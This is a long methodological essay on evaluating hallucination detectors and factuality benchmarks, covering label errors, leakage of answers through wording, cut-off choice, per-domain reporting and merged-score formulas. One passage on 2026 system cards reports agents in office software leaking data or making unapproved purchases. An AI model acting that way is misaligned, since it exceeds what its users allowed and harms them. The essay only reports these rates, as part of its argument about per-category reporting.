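The ranking was much more stable in the tournament described in *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), where ten language models took turns writing questions for each other and answering them. A panel of three other models rejected invalid questions and graded the answers. A model gained points for correct answers and for valid questions that its opponent failed to answer correctly, and lost a point for a rejected question.

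In the normal version, a questioner can choose among six domains, so a model might do well by asking about the domains it is strongest in. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a separate tournament in each domain and combined the six results with equal weights. The combined ranking correlated closely with the ranking from the free-choice tournament (Spearman's ρ = 0.976), and no model moved more than one place.

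This correlation measures how much the total changes with the weights. It does not show that the domains agree with each other. To check that, we can compare the ranking in each domain with the equal-weight ranking:

| Domain | Correlation with overall ranking | Wrong answers to valid questions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.96 | 16.2% |
| Code and algorithms | 0.96 | 11.9% |
| Natural science | 0.92 | 5.8% |
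| Language | 0.84 | 10.3% |
| Logic | 0.83 | 15.3% |
| Humanities and social science | 0.26 | 1.7% |

(Each domain is also a sixth of the overall ranking, which raises these correlations a little.)

The exception is humanities and social science, where GPT-5.2 ranks first despite being ninth overall, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranks last despite being fifth overall. But models gave only about 13 wrong answers in 900 rounds in that domain, while the panel rejected about 130 questions. The ranking there therefore mostly reflects which models wrote acceptable questions, along with a good deal of chance, and is weak evidence of which models know more history or law.

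Rankings can be this stable because the ten models differ greatly in ability. In the main tournament, they answered between 64.7% and 98.6% of valid questions correctly. The weakest model would need an enormous advantage in a domain to outrank the strongest there. But GPT o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus were only 0.7 points apart on the FACTS Score, so a strength in any one part could change their order. A high correlation across models of widely different ability is therefore little help in choosing between two of the best.

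*LivingArena* also provides evidence that a model's weaknesses persist across questions. Chen and colleagues used half the games to identify domains where a model had failed at least once, then tested it on new questions from the other half. When a different model wrote the new questions, the answering model failed 18.3% of the time in those domains and 3.6% in the others. Part of this difference must arise because weak models fail in many domains and many models fail in hard domains. A stricter test would subtract each model's average and each domain's average, then check whether the remaining pattern repeats.

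## Finding out why a regime fails

A system can score low in one regime without being weak there. The labels may be wrong, the other regimes may be artificially easy, or a cut-off chosen on other material may not suit this regime. The steps below cover faults in the test before faults in the system, because an undetected test fault makes the later steps misleading.

1. Check the reference labels.
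2. Check whether the way the benchmark was built gives the answers away.
3. Find out whether the system cannot tell right from wrong or only draws the line in the wrong place.
4. Find out whether it lacks knowledge or misuses the evidence it has.
5. Sort the remaining errors by type, change one thing, and rerun on unseen items.

### The running case: code, tool output and documents

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, July 2026) can serve as an example at every step. It tested verifiers on answers about software code, developer tool output, research papers, README files and Wikipedia pages. The researchers started with correct answers and had a language model insert small errors into about half of them. A verifier had to mark the exact characters that the request and the supplied material did not support. The test also includes two older datasets, RAGTruth and PsiloQA.

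Their score is span-F1, which compares the characters a verifier flags with the characters that are wrong:

span-F1 = 2 × (wrong characters flagged) / (all characters flagged + all wrong characters)

In one of their examples, an answer contains the line `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`. The function name is invented, so only the 17 characters of `set_active_device` are wrong. A verifier that flags all 33 characters of the line has a precision of 17/33 and a recall of 100%, so its span-F1 is 34/50, or 68%. If it flagged a whole answer of 1,800 characters, the average length in the code regime, its span-F1 would be below 2%. A second measure, example-F1, ignores where the error is and counts an answer as flagged if the verifier marked any part of it.

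The table compares three verifiers. Kovács and colleagues trained the first two: LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, a detector with 2 billion parameters, and a much smaller encoder that labels each token as supported or unsupported. The third, gpt-oss-120b, is a large general model from OpenAI that received only written instructions.

| Source | Test answers | 2B detector | Small encoder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
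| READMEs | 641 | 0.866 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia | 1,388 | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.658 |
| Research papers | 440 | 0.749 | 0.579 | 0.602 |
| PsiloQA | 2,897 | 0.732 | 0.714 | not run |
| Tool output | 617 | 0.719 | 0.588 | 0.331 |
| Code | 2,015 | 0.602 | 0.508 | 0.177 |
| RAGTruth | 2,700 | 0.574 | 0.528 | not run |
| All | 10,698 | 0.689 | 0.642 | not run |

The overall score is 0.689, but scores range from 0.574 to 0.866 across sources. The ranking of the other two verifiers also depends on the source. On research papers, gpt-oss-120b leads the encoder by 0.023, which could easily be chance with 440 answers. The failure to explain is on code, where it trails the encoder by 0.331, far too much to be chance.

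### Check the labels

A wrong label makes a correct verdict count as an error. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in a sample of 1,749 claims from the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact and three others. Four language models judged every claim. When a model contradicted the label, another model checked whether its reasoning was complete, coherent and justified. People then reviewed the 344 claims still in dispute, spending about four minutes on each.

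The reviewers found 117 mislabelled claims (6.7% of the sample) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%). Only 68 of the 344 disputes were clear mistakes by the models. Of the ambiguous claims, 112 came from the LLM-AggreFact datasets (about 10% of the claims sampled there) and 47 from the other three. To judge one of them, a reader has to know already whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club.

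Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised every verifier's macro F1 and changed the ranking:

| Verifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

Part of MiniCheck's fall may come from the review method. People reviewed only claims where a general language model's output contradicted the label, so every correction moved a label towards such a model's output. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models they used to find these claims, but other general models probably classify claims in similar ways. They also warn against applying their 16% total to the full datasets, because they had first filtered out claims that a model classified as unverifiable.

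The changes were concentrated in some regimes. In AggreFact-CNN, unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 and supported claims rose from 47 to 62. Jev, GPT-6 Astra and two older verifiers all accepted most of the unsupported claims in this regime. Some of those apparent failures are probably label errors.

Reviewing only a system's apparent mistakes slightly overstates its accuracy. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 items correctly, and ten labels are wrong, nine of them on items the system got right. Its measured score is 82%. Reviewing the 18 disagreements corrects nine labels and raises the score to 91%. This is still one point too high, because the system and the label agree on a wrong answer for one item, which the review never checks. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements shows how common such items are.

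The reviewers make mistakes too. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that its trained annotators were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two people decide cases where the labels in two news-summary datasets conflicted with the verdicts of two language models. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. But they had seen the models' verdicts and reasons, which can sway a reviewer. Two reviewers who work separately, without seeing any system's verdict, give better evidence.

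If many systems give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key is worth checking, though the systems may still be wrong. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules. On a question about rheumatic fever, 19 of them gave an answer that the key marked wrong. The models were right, because the key came from a 2017 review and the national guideline had changed in 2020. On a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, the key was right and 25 models gave the old rule.

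In the running case, label errors are unlikely to have caused the low code scores. Kovács and colleagues used a language model to find doubtful labels among all 2,038 code answers, then settled them by checking the repositories themselves. They removed 23 answers, reclassified five as correct and tightened the boundaries of 235 marked spans. The labels for the other new sources had only automated checks.

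The 2B detector's score on RAGTruth, its lowest, is more doubtful. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original labels with a refined set and reports 1,546 cases that differ, including 676 in which the original annotators marked no error. Most of the newly marked passages are unsupported generalisations, small numerical inconsistencies or inferences stated as fact. A detector that finds these errors loses precision under the original labels.

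### Check what the text gives away

Wrong answers can be recognisable from their wording, without any knowledge of the facts. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for this in six datasets using TxtEmb, a baseline that measures the similarity between the words of a wrong answer and those of the reference answer, with no access to the answering model's internal states. On HaluEval, a set of open-domain questions, TxtEmb reached an AUROC of 0.98.

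According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, HaluEval and three of the other datasets place both a correct and a wrong answer in the model's prompt, so a detector that reads the model's internal states can pick up differences in wording between the two. Their own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in this format but 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. The inflated 0.96 is the score that needs explaining, but an evaluator who saw both scores might look for a weakness on freely written answers instead.

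The simplest clue is answer length, which *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors on its own. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) examined PHANTOM, a dataset of questions about company filings, in which wrong answers average 76.5 words and correct ones 35.0. The shortest wrong answer has 28 words, and at least half of the correct ones have 25 or fewer. Flagging every answer of 28 words or more would therefore give a balanced accuracy of at least 75% without using the filings.

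Datasets that look clean need the same check. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as free of the problem because its prompts contain no answers, and TxtEmb scores about 0.50 on it in one of their figures. In their main table, however, TxtEmb scores 0.77, which makes DRIFT's 0.91 on that dataset less impressive.

An evaluator can train a simple classifier on the answers alone, separately in each regime, and measure how much better the real system does. If the classifier does well, the evaluator can match wrong and correct answers by length, or repeat the test with answers that a model wrote without being prompted to make errors.

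The LettuceDetect benchmark largely avoids the length problem, since each error replaces a small part of an otherwise correct answer. But the correct code answers are fixes from real software projects, and one model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote all the errors inserted into them, so a trained detector might learn to recognise Gemma's wording in other people's code. Testing it on new repositories doesn't rule this out, because Gemma wrote the errors there too. All the published baselines read the request and the context along with the answer, so they don't show how well a detector could do from the answer alone.

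### Separate a bad cut-off from a lack of signal

A verifier that returns a score may rank the claims in a regime well and still give poor verdicts, because its cut-off came from other material. Moving the cut-off shows which problem it has. In this invented regime of 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, verifiers A and B make the same number of each kind of error at the standard cut-off of 0.5:

| | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
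|---|---|---|---|
| A, cut-off 0.5 | 95 | 80 | 57.5% |
| A, cut-off 0.8 | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| B, cut-off 0.5 | 95 | 80 | 57.5% |
| B, cut-off 0.8 | 45 | 30 | 57.5% |

Verifier A separates correct from incorrect items in this regime and needs only a higher cut-off. Changing verifier B's cut-off trades one kind of error for the other, so no adjustment of this size will help. The AUROC is roughly 0.84 for A and 0.61 for B. The new cut-off has to be chosen on separate labelled items from the same regime, or the measured improvement will be overstated.

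Comparing a verifier with a trivial one that flags every response helps to spot the problem. *HalluScan* includes such a baseline, which has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate. In the code regime of the running case, 50.3% of the answers contain an error, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 2 × 0.503 / 1.503, or 0.67. MiniCheck-7B, which judges whole answers, has the same F1 there, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, because it flagged essentially every answer. Three other verifiers of whole answers, HHEM-2.1-Open, Lynx-8B and Granite-Guardian-4.1-8B, did no better, with F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.66.

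The F1 of 0.67 is scored on whole answers, so the fair comparison is with the 2B detector's example-F1 of 0.835, not its span-F1 of 0.602. Precision and recall at one cut-off can't show whether MiniCheck-7B's problem on code is like A's or like B's, but its AUROC on the same answers would.

### Separate missing knowledge from misused evidence

An answering model may fail because it doesn't know a fact or because it handles the fact badly. Epstein separated the two by asking each question twice, once on its own and once with the exact clause of the rule that contains or determines the answer. The results of the two runs form four outcomes. The table counts them over 3,398 pairs of a model and a question, leaving out questions that a model declined to answer when it had no rule:

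| | Right with the rule | Wrong with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | Correct: 2,607 | Distracted: 26 |
| **Wrong without it** | Recall failure: 684 | Reasoning failure: 81 |

Recall failures make up 86% of the 791 failed pairs, so a search step that reliably fetched the right clause would eliminate most of the models' errors on these questions. In an earlier experiment with ten of the models, live web search raised all of them to between 84% and 95%. Epstein did not test a product that fetched an outdated or neighbouring clause, which might do much worse.

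The smaller cells are less certain. Two identical runs of one model differed on 2.8% of results, so the reasoning failures (2.4% of pairs) and the distracted cases (0.8%) could be mostly random variation. Scoring errors can also look like reasoning failures. In an earlier release, the scoring program marked "the entire limb" wrong because the answer key had "entire_limb". After Epstein gave nine such questions a list of possible answers, the reasoning failures on them fell from 107 to 16, though the lists also made those questions easier.

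Some supplied clauses contain the answer word for word, so on those questions the second run tests whether the model can copy. Recall failures made up 92% of the failed pairs on those questions and 81% on the others, so the main finding holds for both groups. One general practitioner wrote all the answer keys, and nobody has reviewed them independently.

A recall failure can still mean two things. The model may never have learned the rule, or it may have learned an old one. Epstein could classify 153 of the 571 wrong answers from the July runs, and 66% of those gave a superseded Australian rule, 22% a foreign rule and 12% a rule that does not exist. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, build this distinction into a benchmark of 9,448 items, which has no connection with the detector called PRISM. They trace hallucinations to three stages of answering (memory, reasoning and following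 instructions) and divide the memory stage in two:

- **Knowledge missing.** The model never learned the fact, for example because the event happened after its training.
- **Knowledge error.** The model learned something false or outdated.
- **Reasoning error.** The model has the facts it needs but combines them wrongly.
- **Instruction error.** The answer breaks an explicit constraint, such as a word limit.

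Among the 24 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have nearly the same average hallucination rate, 13.9% and 14.3%. Claude fails about half as often on items about missing knowledge (6.4% vs. 12.8%), while Gemini does better on instructions (10.9% vs. 15.8%). Adding a search tool would probably narrow the knowledge gap but leave the instruction gap unchanged.

Wu and colleagues categorize each item in advance by the kind of failure it is meant to provoke, but a model might still fail a reasoning item because it misread the question. Epstein's method gives more direct evidence about a particular failure because only the supplied rule differs between the two runs. However, it requires a short text that settles each question.

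Verifiers usually have the evidence already, so the comparable experiment is to add what is missing. Code answers often mention functions defined in files that the verifier isn't given, and these could reasonably be flagged as unsupported. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the missing definitions, including those from outside software libraries. The general models still did badly, which suggests they misused the evidence. In a small follow-up, one model treated truncated context alone as a sign that a reference was invented.

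### Sort the errors, change one thing and rerun

By this point the remaining errors are probably the system's own, and reading a sample of them suggests what to change. Seo and colleagues sorted the 68 clear mistakes in their review and found that the verifier had overlooked a detail of the claim in 47% of them and misread the evidence in 37%, while only 7% were numerical slips.

They also tested a fix for one weakness. MiniCheck 7B did well on most datasets but badly on Hover and CoverBench, where a verifier must combine several facts. They trained one 8B verifier on an existing dataset and another on the same data plus 25,200 synthetic examples that require several steps of reasoning. The extra examples raised macro F1 from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover, while the scores on LLM-AggreFact and SciFact rose by one point or less. This pattern is good evidence that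 the weakness was in combining facts. The evidence would be stronger if it came from new items, since the same test items had revealed the weakness.

Chen and colleagues had a model write nine kinds of wrong answers to questions about company filings, then tested whether a prompted language model could detect them. The detector missed 5.3% of the errors about regulations but 46.8% of those in PHANTOM's original style. It never used the label "instruction drift", which suggests that its prompt did not offer that label. In most categories, miss rates rose with the distance between the wrong answer and the correct one, so the detector caught small changes more easily than large rewrites. Miss rates did not rise with the length of the filing.

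A redesigned prompt then raised the detector's accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%. But the redesign changed several things at once, and Chen and colleagues measured the gain on the same 4,086 examples they had studied to design the prompt. By their description, the new detector also compares each answer with the correct one, which nobody has when a detector is in use. Sorting the errors was informative, but the 15-point gain is weak evidence that the new prompt would work better in practice.

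A rerun should cover every regime, because a remedy for one can worsen results in the others. Wu and colleagues compared the base Llama 3.1 8B model with a version trained on worked mathematics problems. After the training, the hallucination rate fell from 95.0% to 89.1% on mathematics, but rose from 43.2% to 67.0% on items about false or outdated knowledge and from 35.3% to 61.9% on instructions.

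In the running case, Kovács and colleagues read the general models' errors and found that most came from flagging correct, newly written code as unsupported. A bug fix is new code, so its lines do not appear in the repository. The verifier should check whether they follow from the request and fit the existing code. The generic instructions may encourage the mistake, since they describe the context as "the only trusted evidence" and count any behaviour not stated in it as an error.

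To test this, the researchers changed the instructions to suit the task. The table shows the results on code for gpt-oss-120b and for a second general model, Nemotron-3-Ultra:

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, generic instructions | not given | not given | 0.177 |
| gpt-oss-120b, task-aware instructions | 0.135 | 0.501 | 0.212 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, generic instructions | 0.108 | 0.665 | 0.186 |
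| Nemotron-3-Ultra, task-aware instructions | 0.132 | 0.589 | 0.216 |
| Small encoder, trained | 0.619 | 0.430 | 0.508 |

The better instructions closed only about a tenth of the gap between gpt-oss-120b and the encoder. Nemotron-3-Ultra had flagged roughly six times as many characters as were wrong, and it still flagged four and a half times as many with the new instructions. The prompt's wording is therefore a small part of the cause.

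Training on code examples seems to matter much more than model size. LettuceDetect-large, an older detector that works the same way as the small encoder but was trained on ordinary documents, scores 0.172 on code. The two also have different underlying models, so this is not a clean comparison. An 8B model trained on the same examples as the encoder scores 0.507, almost exactly the encoder's result.

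These results still leave two explanations. The trained detectors may have learned how to judge new code, or they may have learned what Gemma's inserted errors look like. The inserted errors are also small, because the researchers wanted precise labels and discarded edits that changed too much of an answer. If real coding assistants make larger mistakes, such as solving the wrong problem, the benchmark gives little evidence of whether a detector would notice them. The detector in the study of company filings missed large departures more often than small ones. Kovács and colleagues also caution that their figures do not measure how common hallucinations are in real use. Testing the detectors on a few hundred hand-labelled mistakes that coding assistants made in ordinary work would help to decide between the two explanations. If the trained detectors kept most of their lead there, recognising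 Gemma's style could not be the main reason for it.

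## Reporting the regimes and choosing the weights

Few users have the same mix of material as the test set. A newspaper may check almost nothing but news, while a maker of programming tools checks mostly code. If the published results include each regime's score, both can weight the scores to match their own material and work out which system suits them. A merged average alone leaves them with the weights the benchmark's makers chose.

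### A specimen report

Suppose two invented verifiers, A and B, judge whether documents support 1,600 claims. A report on them would first define the regimes, which the evaluators fixed before running either system:

| Regime | Which claims belong to it | Claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | The evidence is the text of a news article | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| Tables | The evidence includes a table, even inside an article or a code file | 400 | 100 (25%) |
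| Code | The evidence is source code, with no table | 200 | 100 (50%) |

It would then give the results for each regime:

| Regime | System | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | No verdict | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | A | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 0 | 92% (90–94) |
| News | B | 50 of 200 (25%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 6 | 88% (86–90) |
| Tables | A | 30 of 100 (30%) | 42 of 300 (14%) | 8 | 80% (76–84) |
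| Tables | B | 24 of 100 (24%) | 57 of 300 (19%) | 3 | 79% (75–83) |
| Code | A | 45 of 100 (45%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 20 | 55% (48–62) |
| Code | B | 28 of 100 (28%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 | 70% (63–76) |

Accuracy here is the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of claims in the regime, so a missing verdict counts as an error. Both systems judged the same claims, so the report should also give the paired differences in accuracy. A leads by 4 points on news (95% interval 1.5 to 6.5) and by 1 point on tables (−2.9 to 4.9), and B leads by 15 points on code (7.1 to 22.9).

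Readers can use the two error rates and the base rate to adjust the scores to their own material. If half of a reader's news claims are unsupported rather than a fifth, A's expected accuracy on news falls from 92% to 87.5%, even if its two error rates stay the same.

Missing verdicts need their own column because evaluators handle them in different ways. Leaving them out would raise A's accuracy on code from 55% to 61%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's safety filters blocked some test prompts before they reached Claude Fable 5. Testers who used the API received a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Two published scores for "Claude Fable 5" could therefore differ because another model had answered some of the questions.

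Refusals and errors also need separate columns when one index combines them, as the AA-Omniscience Index does. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 came first on that index but had only the 15th-lowest hallucination rate.

### What each merged score answers

The merged scores come last, each with its formula. In the specimen, the choice of formula decides which system wins:

| Merged score | What it estimates | A | B |
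|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled: right verdicts / 1,600 | Performance on this test set | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Macro: (news + tables + code) / 3 | Performance if each regime matters equally | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| News desk: 0.80 × news + 0.15 × tables + 0.05 × code | Performance for a newspaper | 88.4% | 85.8% |
| Developer tool: 0.10 × news + 0.20 × tables + 0.70 × code | Performance for a programming product | 63.7% | 73.6% |
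| Worst regime: the lowest of the three | A floor across the regimes | 55% | 70% |

The pooled score suits users whose claims resemble the test set in both subject and base rate. For other users, it mostly reflects how much of each kind of material the benchmark's makers could collect.

The **macro** score weights every regime equally, so splitting one regime into several can change which verifier comes out ahead. Counting RAGTruth as four regimes did this for two older verifiers. In the specimen, splitting news into four topics with equal scores would put A ahead by 83.8% to 83.5%.

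A **use-weighted** score multiplies each regime's score by that regime's share of the claims in a stated use, then adds the results. It estimates the share of correct verdicts in that use if the claims within each regime resemble those in the test. The news desk and the developer tool should choose different systems, and neither is close to the mix of claims at which its choice would change.

Use-weighting can hide failures on rare material, because it gives that material very little weight. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open-source models failed to predict about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt described the patient's relevant features. If rare diseases made up 1% of a service's questions, those failures would lower its score by only 0.6 points. Operators who are concerned about such failures can weight each regime by the harm its errors do as well as by its share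 of use. Per 100 claims at the news desk, A makes 3.35 fewer errors than B on news and tables and 0.75 more on code. B is the better choice if an error about code does more than about 4.5 times as much harm as any other error.

The **worst-regime** score suits a buyer with a minimum requirement. A buyer who needs 65% accuracy on every kind of material can rule out A, whatever its average. B scored 70%, but its interval starts at 63%, so it may not qualify either. The lowest of several scores also tends to be low partly by chance. Splitting a regime into smaller ones can lower the worst accuracy but can't raise it, because a regime's accuracy is an average of its parts. This means worst-regime scores aren't comparable between benchmarks that divide their material differently.

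### The range of weights over which a ranking holds

Instead of choosing one set of weights, evaluators can report which weights favour each system. Let n, t and c be the shares of news, tables and code, which add up to 1. Then

A's lead = 4n + t − 15c

In the specimen, the share of code settles most cases:

- If code is below 6.25% of the claims, A leads however the rest divides between news and tables.
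- If code is above 21.1%, B leads however the rest divides.
- Between those shares, the order depends on the split, and more news favours A.

The limits come from applying the break-even formula to a mix of tables and code (1/16) and to a mix of news and code (4/19). A report can state both in one sentence, which answers the question for nearly every reader.

A user who knows only roughly what material to expect can check a range of shares. Suppose a newspaper expects tables to make up 10% to 20% of its claims and code 2% to 10%. A's lead is a weighted sum, so its smallest and largest values lie at the corners of that range, where each share is at its lowest or highest. A leads by 3.3 points when both shares are at their lowest and by 1.5 points when both are at their highest. The same check works with more regimes, though a computer has to find the corners.

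These limits apply to the measured scores, and sampling error makes them less exact. In a mix of only news and code, A's lead is statistically clear only when code makes up less than about 9% of it, and B's only when code makes up more than about 39%. Between those shares, the test can't separate the two systems.

B leads in 74% of all possible combinations of the weights n, t and c. Users don't choose their weights at random, so this percentage isn't the chance that B suits a given user.

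### What missing rules do to scores

Reweighting works only if readers know how each regime's score was computed. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, compared the documentation and released code of eight cybersecurity benchmarks (48,662 questions in 23 tasks) on nine settings, from prompt wording to the rule for combining scores. Of the 72 combinations of benchmark and setting, the documentation left 36 undefined and contradicted the code in 8. Seven benchmarks did not define which answers count in the score's denominator, and three did not define how to combine results.

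A score can be absurd if its denominator is undefined. In one task, a model has to name the type of weakness behind a reported software vulnerability. The scoring program could read only 2 of 1,000 answers from Google's Gemma-4, and both were correct. Gemma-4's score is therefore 100.0% of the readable answers but 0.2% of all answers. Neither figure measures what the model knows. When Berriche and colleagues used a language model to read the answers and also standardised the other settings, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. Reporting the number of unreadable answers next to the score would have made the problem obvious.

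In another benchmark, the program left out severity ratings it could not read. Counting them as the worst possible errors lowered the scores of nine of the ten models by a median of 55.9 points.

Scores also depend on the rule for partial credit. On identifying the group behind an attack, Qwen3.6 scored 32% under strict marking and 62% when related groups also earned credit. Of two benchmarks that test severity ratings for vulnerabilities, one reports an average error, where lower is better, and the other converts the error to a percentage, where higher is better, so a plain average of the two would be meaningless.

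Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models with the nine settings standardised as far as each benchmark allowed. Nine of the models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The experiment changed many settings at once, so it does not show how much of the movement came from denominators or averaging. Others could also reasonably standardise the settings differently. These limits do not apply to the Gemma-4 result, because both denominators were applied to the same answers.

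Their recommendation that evaluators store the raw outputs makes many of these disputes easy to settle, because anyone with access can then apply a new denominator, partition or set of weights without running the models again.

### The case for a single number

One good reason for benchmarks to publish a single score is that buyers have to choose one system, and a table with different winners in different rows doesn't settle which. A use-weighted score also gives buyers a single number, but lets them set the weights. Benchmark makers can help by publishing regime scores in a spreadsheet-readable format, along with two or three worked examples of common uses.

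The second reason is that many small cells make cherry-picking easy. With eleven regimes, almost every vendor can find one that it won and advertise it. If evaluators fix the partition in advance and publish every cell, readers can spot this more easily, but a vendor can still quote one row. A single score can be abused in the same way, because somebody chooses its formula. In the specimen, A's vendor would quote the pooled score and B's vendor the macro score. Evaluators should therefore name the headline formula before they see any results.

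A harder objection is that results from small regimes are noisy. With 45 code claims instead of 200, and the same rate of disagreement, the interval around B's 15-point lead on code would include zero. A macro average has the same problem, because the noisy regime still makes up a third of it. The interval around B's 3.3-point macro lead just excludes zero with 200 code claims, but would include it with 45. A pooled score is more stable, but only because it gives the code claims less weight. If a regime is too small to support any conclusion, the remedy is to add items or to state plainly that the test cannot compare the systems there.

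The last objection, that nobody knows the right weights, is true for a public leaderboard with many kinds of user, and no formula solves it. But a single organisation can estimate its own weights by sampling its requests. If 20 of 200 sampled requests concern code, the 95% interval for code's share runs from 7% to 15%. If the rest concern news, A has the higher score at both ends of that interval. The organisation would have to sample again from time to time because the shares may drift. For example, people may send a tool more code once it handles code well.

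One argument against separate scores is that they add little information to a single average. Berriche and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which scores vary most, and found that a single dimension explains 95% of the variance in their table of tasks and models. They conclude that most tasks measure the same broad ability.

However, they describe a table with tasks in rows and models in columns, standardised by column. If that description is exact, standardising removed each model's average, and the 95% may largely reflect the same tasks being hard for every model. The model rankings are less consistent with a single ability. The two severity-rating tests ranked the ten models very differently (Kendall's τ = 0.29), as did two tests of naming the attacker (0.24), although different scoring rules explain much of this.

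### When a merged average is enough

A merged average is enough to choose between two systems if both answered the same items, one leads in every regime, and the metric's overall score is the average of its regime scores weighted by item count, as with accuracy. It is also enough if the test set is a random sample of the user's own requests, all errors matter equally, and the user only needs to know the overall error rate.

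Averages are also useful for cutting a long list of candidate models to a short one. Wang measured the "effective dimensionality" of a suite of twelve benchmarks, which is 1 if all the benchmarks are perfectly correlated and 12 if they are unrelated. It was 2.1 over 295 models of very different ability, so an average captures much of what separates a weak model from a strong one. Among the better half of the models it rose to 4.8, so an average is a poor way to choose from the short list.

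Wang suggests that leaderboards replace exact ranks with groups of models that the benchmarks cannot reliably separate. By that rule, the top 20 models in the suite form two groups of ten. The suite covers general abilities such as mathematics and following instructions, so the dimensionality of a factuality benchmark could be higher or lower.

### Reporting norms and the system cards of 2026

Reporting results by group is a well-established norm. The original template for model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models, includes a section for results on each relevant group and on combinations of groups. The 2021 guide to disaggregated evaluations calls for a record of the choices made. Berriche and colleagues also want reports to include the exact prompt, the program or judge that scores the answers, the denominator, the averaging rule and the rate of invalid answers.

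AI companies now publish much longer system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Two from September 2026 only partly follow these norms when reporting factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factuality on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for errors, measuring how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The card correctly warns that these rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the conversations are a hard subset. It discusses how the improvement varies with reasoning settings but does not discuss any subject separately. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists the same test as its only one for hallucinations.

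Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the public part of AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics. Mythos 5.1 has a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5. The card also breaks the answers into correct, incorrect and abstained, which explains the difference. Mythos 5.1 abstains less, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Reporting abstentions separately is good practice, but the card does not discuss any of the 41 topics, so a hospital or law firm cannot tell how the model performs in its own field.

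Product announcements also use merged figures. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that OpenAI tested financial, medical and legal prompts together and found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer responses with an error than GPT-5.5 Instant. If the older model had given the same number of such responses in each field, reductions of 90%, 90% and 24% would also average 68%.

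Both companies publish breakdowns of other behaviour, and OpenAI's shows why they are useful. Its card reports how often models working as agents in office software cause harmful outcomes, such as leaking data or making a purchase without approval. In the test without a policy on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol has a lower overall rate than GPT-5.6 Luna (18.8% against 19.7%) but a higher rate in four of the seven categories, including unauthorised transactions (38.0% against 33.5%). The table has no item counts or intervals, so readers can't tell which of these gaps are noise.

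The same card has a good example of a published formula, which adjusts HealthBench scores for answer length. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Terra leads GPT-6 Astra 58.7 to 56.9 before the adjustment and trails 57.0 to 58.3 after it. OpenAI publishes both scores, the average lengths and the rate, so readers who disagree with the penalty can undo it.

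### A checklist for a published result

1. Do the definitions put every item in exactly one regime, and did the evaluators fix them before scoring?
2. Does each regime have an item count and a base rate, with enough items of the rarer class?
3. How many answers were refusals, blocked or unreadable, and are they in the denominator?
4. Are both kinds of error there, so that a reader can apply a different base rate or cost?
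5. Does the merged score have a formula, and do the regime scores reproduce it?
6. Does the same system win on the pooled score, on the macro score and with the reader's own weights?
7. Does the interval around the paired gap exclude zero in the regimes that matter to the reader, after correction for the number of regimes tested?
8. Can anyone obtain the individual verdicts and calculate the scores again?
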